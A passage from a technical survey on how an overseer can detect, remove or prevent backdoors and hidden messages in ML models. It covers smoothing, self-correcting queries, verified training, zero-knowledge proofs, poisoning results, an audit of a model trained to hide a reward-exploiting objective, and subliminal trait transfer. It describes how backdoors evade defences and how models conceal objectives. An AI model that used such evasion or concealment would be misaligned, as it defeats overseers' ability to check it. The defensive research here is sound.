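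Anwar and colleagues trained a model to use code words while tracking coin flips. The normalised gap was 0.92 when the sentinel knew none of the code words and 0.29 when it knew half of them. Letting the sentinel reason for longer narrowed the gap because it sometimes worked out the code. The researchers also trained a model to paraphrase the coded reasoning, aiming to shrink the gap without changing the receiver's answers. The paraphrases nearly eliminated the gap by making the content clear to the sentinel, so paraphrasing can reveal hidden content instead of destroying it.

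In another experiment, a model was trained to summarise loan applications and then decide from the summary alone. The training data always rejected English applicants and accepted Welsh ones. When penalised for mentioning nationality, the model learned to describe English applicants negatively and Welsh ones positively. The untrained version of the model, acting as sentinel, predicted the decisions from these summaries just as well, with 88% accuracy, so there was no positive gap. By this definition the summaries contain no steganography, although they pass on a forbidden reason for refusing a loan.

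## Removing a flaw without finding it

An overseer can destroy a hidden message in a report by rewording the report, even without knowing whether it contains one. A similar approach can work on a flawed model. Even if the overseer can't tell which models have a backdoor, it can put every model it receives through a procedure that removes any backdoor.

Throwing the model away and training another would remove whatever the firm had planted without anyone having to find it, but the bank would also lose the model it was paying for. A useful mitigation has to keep most of the model's accuracy and cost much less than a new model.

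### Averaging over noise

Goldwasser and colleagues propose running the model on many noisy copies of each input and averaging the results. Let $h$ be a model with outputs between −1 and 1, and let $t$ be a list of independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The smoothed model is

$$\tilde h(x)=\mathbb{E}_t[h(x+t)].$$

If two inputs are close together, their noisy copies largely overlap, so the averages can't differ much:

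$$|\tilde h(x)-\tilde h(y)|\le\frac{e\sqrt2}{\sigma}\,\|x-y\|.$$

The constant $e\sqrt2$ is about 3.84, so a trigger that moves the input by a tenth of $\sigma$ can change the output by at most 0.38. This holds for every $h$, even one the firm built maliciously. The bank can't compute the average exactly, but it can estimate it to within 0.1 with 95% confidence from about 740 noisy copies of the input, whatever the size of the model.

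Smoothing also blurs the part of the model without the flaw, so guaranteeing accuracy requires assumptions about the true function $f^*$ and the inputs. The values of $f^*$ at any two inputs must differ by at most $L$ times the distance between them, and the inputs must be spread uniformly over some region. The average error then grows by at most $2L\sigma\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates in an input. The bank can also measure the smoothed model's accuracy on labelled applications, so it doesn't have to rely on these assumptions.

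Choosing $\sigma$ is difficult. For the bound to cover the random-features key of length 20 from the earlier example, $\sigma$ has to be well above 20. If the numbers in the input are around 1 in size, noise on that scale overwhelms them.

A firm that knows $\sigma$ can also evade smoothing by using triggers much larger than the noise. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a version of the signature backdoor could do this with an error-correcting code, which spreads the signature over more of the input so that the check can still read it after the bank adds noise. Smoothing is therefore a defence only if the bank knows how large a change a customer could make without anyone noticing.

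### Further training

The bank might instead train the classifier a little more on its own data and hope that this breaks the backdoor. The usual training method, gradient descent, calculates how a slight change to each weight would affect the error, then nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive further training by the bank. The bank can't forge a signature, so its training data contain no valid ones, and the signature check outputs "no" on every example. If the check ends in a ReLU or a yes-or-no threshold, slight changes to its weights don't change that output, so the gradient for those weights is zero and gradient descent doesn't change them.

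Goldwasser and colleagues also prove, more generally, that anyone can rewrite any network $N$ as a network $N'$ that computes the same function and that gradient descent never changes, whatever measure of error it tries to reduce. $N'$ runs three copies of $N$ side by side and takes a majority vote. Changing one weight in one copy can alter at most one vote, which never changes the result. Small changes to the unit that counts the votes have no effect either. It adds up three votes of 0 or 1 and compares the total with 1.5, but since the copies always agree, any threshold between 0 and 3 would give the same answer. A gradient measures the effect of changing one weight at a time, so here it is zero. $N'$ has one more layer than $N$ and is about three times the size.

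The theorem gives less protection to a backdoor that has to withstand white-box inspection, because a bank that can see three identical copies and a vote can delete two copies and train the third. The random-features backdoor is undetectable because the network looks exactly like the output of the honest training code. Tripling the network would remove that resemblance, since the honest code doesn't produce three copies, but it wouldn't expose the key, because anyone could triple an honest network in the same way.

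Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether their white-box backdoors can survive further training. For random features, the key generally keeps working if training moves only the output weights, because the key acts on the features themselves. If training also moves the hidden weights, the key fails once its inner products drift about a quarter away from half-integers. For a key of length 20, random changes of around 1% of a typical weight are enough to cause this. But an ordinary input of length 1,000 is fifty times as long as the key, so changes of that size would scramble the honest features far more. This suggests that training gentle enough to preserve the classifier could also preserve the backdoor. The argument is rough, because gradient descent doesn't move weights at random.

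### Correcting a program that is sometimes wrong

*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) points out another weakness of smoothing. Smoothing prevents a small change from flipping a verdict, but it doesn't make the verdict right. Suppose the firm's classifier approves every application that closely resembles one favoured customer's. It will approve the noisy copies too, so smoothing leaves the error in place, and the classifier's overall accuracy will hardly suffer. The paper's defence avoids this by querying the model at points scattered over the whole range of inputs instead of near the input being judged.

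The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct themselves. Take a program $P$ that should add or subtract two numbers modulo $n$ but is wrong on 15% of inputs, scattered at random. To add $x$ and $y$, the overseer picks a random number $u$ and computes

$$P\big(P(x,+,u),\,+,\,P(y,-,u)\big).$$

If all three calls succeed, $u$ cancels out. With $n=100$, $x=37$, $y=45$ and $u=80$, the inner calls give 17 and 65, and the outer call gives 82.

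All three calls succeed with probability $0.85^3$, or about 61%, which is worse than calling $P$ once. But the overseer can repeat the calculation with a fresh $u$ each time and take the majority answer. After 101 repetitions, the majority is wrong about 1% of the time. Repeating the original call $P(x,+,y)$ would not help, because $P$ makes the same mistake every time.

This calculation assumes the errors are scattered at random. An agent that wanted to spoil sums beginning with 37 could make $P$ wrong whenever the first number is 37. That affects only 1% of additions when $n=100$, but $P(37,+,u)$ would fail for every $u$.

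To defeat an agent that places its errors deliberately, each call must by itself be equally likely to land on any possible input. Suppose $f(x)$ should equal $ax$ modulo $n$ for some unknown $a$. Then

$$f(x)=f(x+u)-f(u),$$

and $x+u$ and $u$ are each uniformly random. Even if the agent chooses which 15% of inputs to corrupt, both calls succeed at least 70% of the time, and the majority of 101 repetitions is wrong less than once in 10,000. Complexity theorists call a problem randomly self-reducible if solving it on random inputs is enough to solve it on any particular one.

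### What the defence needs to assume

An oblivious defence must produce nearly the same result as a clean model would, whatever model the firm delivered. Goldwasser and colleagues need the suspect model to be accurate on average, which the bank can test, and the true function to belong to a known family, such as nearly linear functions. The bank generally has to assume the second condition, but that condition concerns how customers repay loans, which the firm doesn't control.

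How well the firm hid the flaw makes no difference. The conditions can hold for a model with an obfuscated or statistically undetectable backdoor as easily as for one without a backdoor, and the overseer needs only black-box access to the model.

The guarantee holds for every input, including one that the attacker picked to suit the flaw, whereas the run-time detection game required the trigger to be random. However, the attacker no longer chooses the distribution of inputs.

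### Cleaning one answer

Sometimes the bank needs only a clean answer for the current application, which can be much easier to get than a clean model. Suppose the firm's model predicts a credit limit from $n=100$ numbers, and the true limit is nearly a linear function of them. The formula that uses $x+u$ and $u$ no longer works, because the inputs now fill a bounded region and $x+u$ may fall outside it, where the bank has no evidence that the model is accurate.

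Goldwasser and colleagues instead pick two random points on a straight line with the application, so that each point by itself is uniformly distributed over the region. The true limit changes linearly along that line, so the bank fits a line through the model's outputs at the two points and reads off the value at the application. It repeats this with new points and takes the median, so a few corrupted outputs do no harm.

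This method makes the answer less precise. Nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional region is close to its edge. In a ball of 100 dimensions, fewer than 3 points in 100,000 lie within 90% of the radius. The two points therefore tend to be close to each other and far from the application, so a small error in either output tilts the line a lot. To guarantee a clean answer within $\delta$, both the model and some linear function must be within $\delta/20n$ of the truth on nearly all inputs. In 100 dimensions, guaranteeing a credit limit to within \$1,000 requires both to be accurate to within 50 cents on those inputs.

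Within that \$1,000, the firm can still decide where a chosen customer's limit falls. A refined version removes this bias on average by comparing the model's outputs with some labelled examples. It also reduces the growth in error from order $n$ to order $n^{0.9}$, but assumes the noise in the true labels is harmless and independent of the inputs.

If the truth is nearly a polynomial of degree $k$, the bank draws $k+1$ points on the line and fits a curve through them. The error can now grow by a factor of order $(nk^2)^k$. With 100 numbers and degree 3, that is about 700 million, ignoring constants. Goldwasser and colleagues show that growth of order at least $n^{ck}$, for some constant $c$, is unavoidable in a related setting, so a better method probably can't remove the problem.

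### Cleaning the whole model

The third family consists of functions with yes-or-no inputs, written as +1 and −1. Every such function is a weighted sum of parities, which are products of some of the inputs. Suppose the right rule is to approve a loan if at least two of three particular facts are true. As a formula this is

$$\tfrac12\left(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3\right),$$

even if the application contains a thousand other facts. A function is Fourier-heavy with threshold $\tau$ if every parity that appears in it has a weight of at least $\tau$ in size. Here $\tau=\tfrac12$.

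If the suspect model is wrong on at most $(\tau/12)^2$ of all inputs, or 0.17% in this example, its weight on each parity is within $\tau/3$ of the true weight. Parities that belong in the rule then have weights of at least ⅓ in the suspect model, and the rest have weights of at most ⅙. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm finds the parities with large weights by querying the model, without checking every parity. The bank then discards the model and estimates the four weights from its own labelled examples. The firm can influence the result only through the list of parities, and every sufficiently accurate model gives the same list.

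The three methods require the following resources, where the chance of failure becomes negligible as the parameter $s$ grows, and $\varepsilon_0$ and $\varepsilon_1$ are the squared errors allowed before and after cleaning.

| True function | What the method cleans | Labelled examples | Queries to the suspect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly linear (basic version) | One answer | None | $O(s)$ |
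| Nearly polynomial, degree $k$ | One answer | None | $O(ks)$ |
| Close to Fourier-heavy | Whole model | $O\!\left(\frac{s+\log(1/\tau)}{\tau^2(\varepsilon_1-\varepsilon_0)}\right)$ | Polynomial in $n$, $1/\tau$ and $s$ |

Whether cleaning a model is better than training a new one depends on the family of functions. Learning a linear function takes a number of examples proportional to $n$, so a bank with a few hundred past loans could fit its own linear model of 100 numbers and ignore the firm's. A polynomial of degree 3 in 100 numbers has about 177,000 coefficients, so cleaning would save many labels if anyone could supply a precise enough model.

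The Fourier method can let a powerful overseer clean a suspect model when learning a correct one from scratch would take too long. Decision trees of depth $\log_2 n$, for example, are Fourier-heavy with $\tau=2/n$. The standard way to learn them from random examples takes about $n^{\log_2 n}$ steps, or $10^{30}$ when $n$ is 1,000, and researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method exists. Cleaning a suspect model takes only polynomial time, but the model must be wrong on fewer than 3 inputs in 100 million. Confirming that would take about 100 million test cases without an error.

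### When removing a flaw also reveals it

Once the bank has a clean answer, it can compare that answer with the suspect model's. If they differ, this application has probably triggered a flaw in the model. Greg Gluch and Shafi Goldwasser formalised this as a theorem in the April 2025 version of *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* In their setting, a defender trains a model honestly and publishes it, but keeps some information private. An attacker studies the model and submits a batch of inputs. A defence by detection must flag any batch on which the model makes too many mistakes, while a defence by mitigation may answer the batch in some other way.

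For every classification task, a detector exists if and only if a mitigation does. A detector becomes a mitigation by passing on the model's answers along with its flag. To turn a mitigation into a detector, the defender runs it and flags the batch if its answers differ from the model's on more than a fraction $4\varepsilon$ of inputs, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted error rate. This works because each input has only one right answer, so two sets of mostly right answers must mostly agree. The second conversion loses some precision. If the mitigation keeps errors to 1%, the resulting detector is guaranteed to catch a batch only when the model is wrong on more than 7% of the inputs.

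"Detection" here means run-time detection, so a disagreement doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model. Gluch and Goldwasser also say it is unclear whether the equivalence holds when the trainer is the adversary. But comparing answers doesn't require an honest trainer, so the comparison also applies to the obfuscated functions in the run-time detection game. An overseer that could efficiently recover the right answer at the trigger could also recognise the trigger, by comparing that answer with the function's. The theorem for that game rules this out, so no efficient overseer can repair those functions' answers.

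The equivalence fails for some generative tasks, in which an input can have many valid answers. Two good essays on the same subject may share hardly any sentences, so differences between them don't show that either is bad. Gluch and Goldwasser construct a task with efficient mitigation but no efficient detection. They assume three cryptographic tools: identity-based fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data; publicly verifiable zk-SNARKs, which are short proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement; and signatures that nobody can forge.

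In their task, a question at level $k$ contains a proof that $k$ different signatures exist, and a valid answer must prove that about $k+\sqrt k$ exist. Half of all questions arrive encrypted. An attacker can feed the model's answers back to it as new questions, reaching higher levels until the model fails, and then encrypt the question it failed on. No efficient detector can distinguish this from an ordinary encrypted question. But if the defender trained on 10,000 examples, the attacker can extract questions only up to about level 10,100. With a few hundred more examples, collected after the question arrives, the defender can answer it.

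A later version of the paper also compares parties with unequal resources on classification tasks. If a task is learnable with somewhat less than $\sqrt S$ computation, there is either an attack using about $S$ that fools every defender with much less than $\sqrt S$, or a defence using about $S$ that withstands every attacker with much less than $\sqrt S$, or both. An overseer with more than the square of the agent's resources therefore can't count on having a defence, because the task may have only the attack.

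### Writing and code

The methods for cleaning answers depend on a known relation between the right answer to one question and the right answers to random others. Without such a relation, querying the suspect model is no better than collecting labelled examples. Goldwasser and colleagues show that, for completely patternless functions, any mitigation that uses $k$ examples and $q$ queries can be replaced by an equally accurate one that ignores the model and uses on the order of $k+q$ examples. Even for structured functions, an earlier theorem by Vitaly Feldman implies that queries give no general advantage if the method has to work for every distribution of inputs. The efficient methods above all assume uniformly distributed inputs, an assumption that real loan applications don't meet.

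Mitigation is harder for open-ended writing. Nobody knows a formula that turns essays on random subjects into a good essay on a given one, and an overseer can't take the median of 101 essays. The constructed task shows that mitigation without detection is possible when many answers are valid, but its solution depends on how the task's levels fit together. There appears to be no comparable theorem for ordinary text, and Goldwasser and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that such techniques could one day work on real models.

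Code is a partial exception, because the overseer can apply the correction to the program instead of the agent that wrote it. Suppose an agent writes a fast routine for multiplying matrices of whole numbers modulo a prime. To multiply $A$ by $B$, the overseer draws two random matrices $R$ and $S$ and uses

$$AB=(A-R)(B-S)+(A-R)S+R(B-S)+RS.$$

Each of the four products involves two independent, uniformly random matrices. If the routine is wrong on 1% of inputs, all four products are right at least 96% of the time, wherever the agent put the errors. Repeating the process with new random matrices and taking a majority vote makes a wrong answer much less likely. The overseer has to do the additions and subtractions itself, but for matrices with 1,000 rows and columns these take a few million steps, compared with about a billion for the textbook method of multiplying. A payment system or a login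 page has no such formula, so the overseer would need another way to protect itself.

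## Checking how the model was trained

When no formula can correct a model's answers, an overseer can still check how the model was trained. Suppose the bank specified the training code and data, and can confirm that the firm used both unchanged. That rules out backdoors made by adding a signature check, inserting a malicious circuit before obfuscation or editing the weights after training, because the agreed code does none of these things.

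The random-features backdoor would pass this check, because the firm tampers only with the random weights, and the tampered weights look like honestly drawn ones. The bank therefore has to know how the firm drew the random numbers as well as what they were.

### Random numbers the trainer cannot choose

Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the overseer supply the random numbers, that the trainer prove it sampled them properly, or that several parties generate them jointly.

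If the bank supplies them, the firm can no longer fit the weights to a key. With a tolerance of 0.01, an honest weight vector has a 2% chance of fitting any given random-features key, so the chance that 1,200 all fit it is about $10^{-2039}$. The sparse PCA backdoor fails too, because the firm can't add variance in a secret direction. The flaw behind the statistically undetectable backdoor remains, since honest first layers have it too, but the firm no longer holds a key, and finding one is believed to be infeasible.

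The bank should send the numbers only after the firm has committed to its data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes attacks in which a trainer who knows the current weights makes up training examples that push those weights in any direction the trainer likes. The bank could also draw the weights from thin layers itself, which the firm can no longer do, so a regulator or customer would have to trust the bank.

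To prove that it sampled properly, the firm can put a short seed through a public hash function and use the output as its random numbers. It then proves that the weights came from some seed, which it may keep secret. The firm can still try many seeds and keep its favourite. With a trillion tries it can probably obtain any property that turns up once in a trillion honest draws, but a working random-features key is far rarer. This stops the same three backdoors, provided that the hash function behaves like a random one and the firm didn't design it.

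Choosing among seeds can still bias a model in more ordinary ways. *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity* (Tan, Gascón and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by proving that the finished model is close to the mathematically best one, instead of proving that each training step was done correctly. The method applies to convex problems, which have no misleading local optima, so the seed hardly affects the result of correct training. It doesn't cover deep networks, for which correct training can produce many different models.

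Joint generation stops the same three backdoors and also prevents the bank from planting one. The firm picks a random string and sends the bank a commitment, a short code that fixes the string without revealing it. The bank replies with its own string, and the firm then reveals the first one. They combine the two by writing 0 where the bits agree and 1 where they differ, so 1011 and 0110 give 1101. The result is random if at least one party chose its string at random, so that the other couldn't predict it. The firm sees the result first and might refuse to continue if it dislikes it, so the bank has to treat a refusal as a failed check. If several servers generate the string together, one honest server is enough to make the result random.

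None of these methods stops a backdoor that enters through the training data, and all of them require an agreed training procedure. Goldwasser and colleagues point out that the problem is much harder when the client is buying expertise as well as computing power, because the firm then chooses the procedure. An overseer's extra skill helps here because the overseer can write the procedure itself and leave the agent only the computation.

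### Replaying parts of the run

The bank still has to confirm that the firm used the agreed code, data and random numbers. Repeating the whole run would be the most thorough check, but Choi and colleagues calculate that a government doing this routinely would spend as much on computing as all AI developers combined. The repeated run might not match the original anyway. *Hawkeye* (2026) explains that the same computation can give different numbers on different hardware, or even on the same hardware with a different schedule, and these differences can build up over a long run.

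Short stretches of training are easier to reproduce. According to *SciCheck* (2026), a few training steps from a known state, on known data, give the same weights apart from small rounding differences. The firm can therefore save copies of its weights, called checkpoints, at regular intervals and commit to them. The bank picks some stretches at random, reruns them and compares the results with the checkpoints.

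Replaying randomly chosen updates catches widespread cheating much better than a single act of tampering. If the bank replays each update with a probability of 1%, a firm that falsifies 300 updates escapes detection with probability $0.99^{300}$, or about 5%, but a firm that falsifies only one escapes 99% of the time. One update is enough to replace the weights with a backdoored set, so the bank should always check the starting weights and replay any stretch in which the weights moved unusually far. Choi and colleagues include a check for such jumps.

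Saving every intermediate state of a large model takes a lot of storage. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) instead record a compact fingerprint of the weights before and after each update, and replay a random 1% of updates while training continues. They tested the system on language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In their main tests, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The system detected nearly every data substitution large enough to matter in known poisoning attacks. The verifier knows the full starting state, so it can draw that state itself and rule out tampering with the random numbers. However, the fast version relies on an obfuscated program that runs on the trainer's own machine, and Liu and Sharma have to assume that the trainer can't forge the program's behaviour.

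Choi and colleagues also found a cheap way to check which data the firm used. Models temporarily overfit to examples they have just seen. For an example $d$ and weights $W$, the degree of memorization is

$$\mathcal M(d,W)=\mathbb E_{d'}[\text{loss}(d',W)]-\text{loss}(d,W),$$

where $d'$ ranges over examples the model has never seen. This number jumps at the first checkpoint after the model trains on $d$. Suppose that 10% of unseen examples show a jump below some level, but only 4% of the examples the firm says it used do. If the firm had skipped a share $\kappa$ of its claimed examples, at least $0.1\kappa$ of them should fall below that level, so $\kappa$ is at most about 40%. Together, the checks can cost as little as 1.3% of the original training computation, but Choi and colleagues don't claim that they are provably robust.

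Poisoning adds data, and Liu and Sharma note that the memorization test is worse at exposing undeclared additions than missing data. A poisoner may not need to add much. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor in models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Choi and colleagues accept that a low-compute check will almost certainly miss a change to a few examples.

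### Proofs that keep the model private

The overseer needs the data and the weights to replay training, but the firm may want to keep both secret. A zero-knowledge proof can show that the firm carried out the computation correctly without revealing either. The firm first commits to the data and weights, then writes every operation as an equation between whole numbers modulo a large prime.

Most of these operations are matrix multiplications, which consist of long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains how the sumcheck protocol verifies a sum of $2^n$ terms in $n$ rounds, so a sum of a billion terms takes 30 rounds. In each round the firm sends a short polynomial, and the bank tests it at a random point. Two different polynomials of degree 2 agree at no more than two points, so with about $2^{255}$ points to choose from, a false one almost never passes.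 For operations that aren't sums, such as exponentials, the firm proves that each input and its output appear together in a public table.

Proving how the model was trained takes the firm far longer than checking the proof takes the bank. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), a laptop checked a combined proof for 10,000 training steps in 132 milliseconds, but proving each step took at least 16.8 seconds, or about 47 hours in total. That method covers only fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves the same kind of step, including the calculation of the gradients, for models with up to 13 billion parameters. Xia and colleagues estimate that proving a step takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself, so an hour of fine-tuning would take six weeks to prove.

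Proving a full training run is harder still. Kaizen, the system in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), takes 882 seconds to prove one training step for an image network with 10 million parameters. At that rate, proving 100,000 steps would take nearly three years.

Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, reduce the computation needed by proving less. The firm commits to its finished model, the auditor then chooses some text, and the firm proves how well the model predicts it. They estimate that the proof would take 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion parameters, based on adding up benchmark times for the separate operations. Since the proof doesn't cover how the firm trained the model, it is no better at exposing a backdoor than an ordinary test on the same text.

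In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (June 2026), Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang proposed a design for much larger models. The trainer would commit to its intermediate results during training, while an independent device recorded the traffic between the trainer's computers. An auditor would then ask for proofs about randomly chosen steps and entries. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a model with 405 billion parameters, and that a working prototype is about three years away.

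| System | What it checks | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Sharma | Training, replaying 1% of updates | 2 billion parameters | Up to 19% more time and 11% more memory |
| Kaizen | Each step of full training | 10 million | 882 seconds per step |
| *VeriLoRA* | One step of fine-tuning small added matrices | 13 billion | 122–249 seconds per step for models of 3 billion parameters or more |
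| Liang and colleagues | The finished model's predictions on chosen text | 13 billion | 131 seconds (estimate) |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues | Randomly chosen parts of full training | 405 billion (not built) | 2–10% of training cost (estimate) |

The design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues has two weaknesses against a planted backdoor. The auditor would check 4,605 entries of a matrix. If the trainer altered a single entry out of a million, the auditor would have less than a 0.5% chance of checking it, although the chance of missing a deviation that affects 1% of the entries is only $10^{-20}$. The trainer also chooses the starting weights it commits to. The first proof covers one training step from those weights but not how the trainer drew them, so the design would still need some form of certified randomness.

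Trusted hardware, which signs a record of what it has run, is much faster than a zero-knowledge proof. According to *OVIG* (2026), the hardware's guarantees depend on how well it isolates the computation and resists side-channel attacks, which extract secrets from clues such as timing.

### Verifying the result of learning

Goldwasser, Rothblum, Shafer and Yehudayoff (2021), in *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, don't use the training history. In their setting, the firm has to convince the bank that a classifier's error rate is close to the lowest that any function in a given class could achieve. The bank can measure the classifier's own error rate with random tests, but it can't easily measure how well all the other functions would have done.

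The firm can help with a short argument. Suppose the class contains every rule that approves people above some income, that 3% of applicants earn less than \$30,000 but would repay, and that another 3% earn more but would default. A cut-off of \$30,000 or higher wrongly refuses the first group, and a lower one wrongly approves the second, so every cut-off is wrong at least 3% of the time. The bank can confirm this by estimating just those two percentages.

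For rules with a separate cut-off for each of $d$ groups, the bank can use this kind of argument to verify that a classifier's error is within about twice the minimum, using on the order of $\sqrt d$ examples. Learning the rules takes on the order of $d$. Mutreja and Shafer prove in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms* (2023) that for any class of VC dimension $d$, verifying that the error is within $\epsilon$ of the minimum takes at least on the order of $\sqrt d/\epsilon^2$ examples. With $d=10^6$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, this lower bound is about 10 million examples, compared with 10 billion for learning, ignoring constants. But Goldwasser, Rothblum and their co-workers construct a class for which verification takes as many examples as learning, up to a logarithmic factor.

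These proofs would not expose the bank's backdoor, because they concern only the average error rate.

### Poisoned examples can teach the overseer

An agent that can only poison the data has less freedom than one that picks the random numbers or edits the weights. Kaneko's result, that an overseer with as many labelled examples as the planter can recover the rule for recognising triggers, has a short proof. Let $V(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is a trigger and 0 otherwise, and let $S$ be a set of inputs labelled by $V$. The planter trains a model on $S$. Let $B$ be a test that outputs 1 if the backdoor fires. Then

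$$h_S(x)=B(\mathrm{Train}(S),x)$$

is itself a classifier for triggers. If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and fires on 2% of other inputs, $h_S$ makes exactly the same errors. An overseer can build such a classifier from its own labelled set.

So if no efficient algorithm can learn a rule from examples, poisoning can't install that rule either. Signature checks and other cryptographic rules are therefore excluded. The theorem assumes that the rule enters training only through the labels, that the training inputs come from the same distribution on which the backdoor later has to work, and that the starting weights and random numbers don't depend on the rule. The random-features backdoor violates the last assumption.

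Kaneko's experiments with four language models used inputs of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under an easy rule, an input was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under a hard rule, it was a trigger if the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by a secret weight, was at least 512 modulo 1,024. With 10,000 poisoned triggers, the backdoored models distinguished new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy under the easy rule, and the overseer's copies with 85% to 93%. Under the hard rule, both stayed between 48% and 51%. The backdoored models still classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly, so they had memorized examples without learning the rule. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning can't learn the hard rule, but with inputs this short, it doesn't show that every other algorithm would fail.

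Three published attacks, based on sentence structure, writing style and word statistics, gave similar results. The backdoored models averaged 79% to 90% accuracy, and the overseer's copies averaged 80% to 88%.

The theorem is about recovering the rule once the overseer has labelled triggers. It doesn't show how to detect a backdoor, find the first trigger or remove the flaw. Kaneko also tried getting the labels from the backdoored model, using an existing search method that proposes likely triggers. In this experiment, the rule required one or more chosen phrases to all appear in the input. With one or two phrases, the overseer needed no more examples than it did with the true labels. With three to eight, it needed about three times as many, and with ten, it usually failed even with 10,000. The search also used the exact response that the planter had trained the model to give, which a real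 overseer might not know.

The training history could supply the missing examples, because it contains the poisoned data. The overseer first has to notice that something in the data is wrong. If it can then recognise the planted responses, it can label the data and train its own detector.

### What auditors found in the training data

Anthropic tested this in an exercise described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a language model to exploit errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. They first trained it on invented documents describing many such errors, such as overrating recipes that contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting some of them. The model went on to exploit others it had only read about. The researchers also trained it not to reveal its objective.

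Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model and did not discover the objective. The successful teams searched the training data, examined the model's internal activity and tried to provoke revealing behaviour.

This suggests that fuller access helps a great deal, but the comparison group was only one team. The exercise also can't separate the value of the data from that of the weights, because the same three teams had both. The documents described the reward-model errors in plain language, so anyone who searched for the right subject could find them. In a follow-up study, researchers who already knew the objective could draw out information about it with only black-box access, by having the model write the user's side of a conversation.

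### Data that look harmless

Reading the training data doesn't help if nothing in it looks suspicious. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) made a language model favour owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that wasn't a plain list of numbers and fine-tuned another copy of the original model on the rest. The copy chose owls as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Harmful tendencies passed from model to model in the same way, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

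The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, which suggests that the numbers carry no message that any reader could decode. Cloud and colleagues prove a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a teacher and a student start with the same weights, and training changes the teacher's by a small amount $\Delta$. If $J$ describes how the outputs respond to small changes in the weights, the teacher's outputs shift by about $J\Delta$. A student that learns to imitate those outputs changes its own weights by about $\eta J^{T}J\Delta$, where $\eta$ is the size of the training step. The inner product of the two changes is

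$$\eta\,\Delta^{T}J^{T}J\Delta=\eta\,\|J\Delta\|^2\ge0.$$

So a small enough training step never moves the student against the teacher's change $\Delta$, whatever inputs the student trains on. If $\Delta$ was a step towards liking owls, the student's step can't go in the opposite direction. The theorem covers only small steps, but the experiments show that the effect can be large in ordinary fine-tuning.

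Kaneko's theorem doesn't apply here, because the training inputs are requests for numbers and the trait appears in conversations about something else. A more capable overseer could read every number and find nothing wrong. It would learn more from a record of where the numbers came from. If another model wrote them and shares a starting point with the model being trained, the overseer can check the model that wrote them for unwanted traits or have an unrelated model write the data instead.

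### Access to the planter's key

A sufficiently complete record could also expose the obfuscated backdoor that no efficient overseer can recognise at run time. As ARC noted, an overseer that had the agent's secret key could easily detect the backdoor, and a full record of the agent's computation would contain that key because it would include the steps before the obfuscation.

ARC therefore proposed a version of the game in which the overseer sees everything the agent computed, as an analogy for watching a model throughout training. ARC did not prove a theorem about this version, and nobody appears to have proved one since. One difficulty is deciding where the record has to begin, since an agent could start from an obfuscated program that somebody else had prepared, and then the key would never appear in the record. Another is that ordinary training leaves a complete record of every weight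 at every step, but nobody draws a key, so the overseer would have to work out from the weights what the model had learned.

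## Reading the model's computation

An overseer with access to a model's weights can also trace the steps the model took to reach a particular answer and check whether they are normal for that model. For decision trees, this check catches nearly every input that triggers a planted change, provided such inputs are rare enough, and it takes almost no extra computation.

### A planted change in a decision tree

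A decision tree classifies an input through a series of yes-or-no questions, where each answer determines the next question. The path ends at a leaf, which gives the verdict. Suppose inputs are strings of random bits and each question is about one bit. If a leaf is at depth $k$, reached after $k$ different questions, a random input reaches it with probability $2^{-k}$, because $k$ particular bits have to match.

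In a tree with 1,000 leaves, each leaf at depth 30 or more receives at most one random input in $2^{30}$, so all such leaves together receive at most $1000/2^{30}$ of the inputs, or about one in a million. Christiano and colleagues use this fact in the run-time detection game by having the overseer reject any input that reaches depth 30 or more.

To see why triggers end up that deep, let $d$ be the depth that the trigger $x^*$ reaches in the original tree $f$, and $d^*$ the depth it reaches in the altered tree $f^*$. Any input that matches $x^*$ on the bits checked along both paths gets the same two verdicts as $x^*$, so the trees disagree on all such inputs. These make up at least $2^{-(d+d^*)}$ of the total. Since the agent may change at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the answers,

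$$2^{-(d+d^*)}\le\varepsilon,\qquad\text{so}\qquad d+d^*\ge\log_2(1/\varepsilon).$$

If $\varepsilon=2^{-60}$, or about one input in $10^{18}$, the depths $d$ and $d^*$ add up to at least 60. The agent chose $f$ before $x^*$ was drawn at random, so $d$ is 30 or more only about once in a million games. Otherwise $d^*$ is at least 31, and the overseer rejects the trigger.

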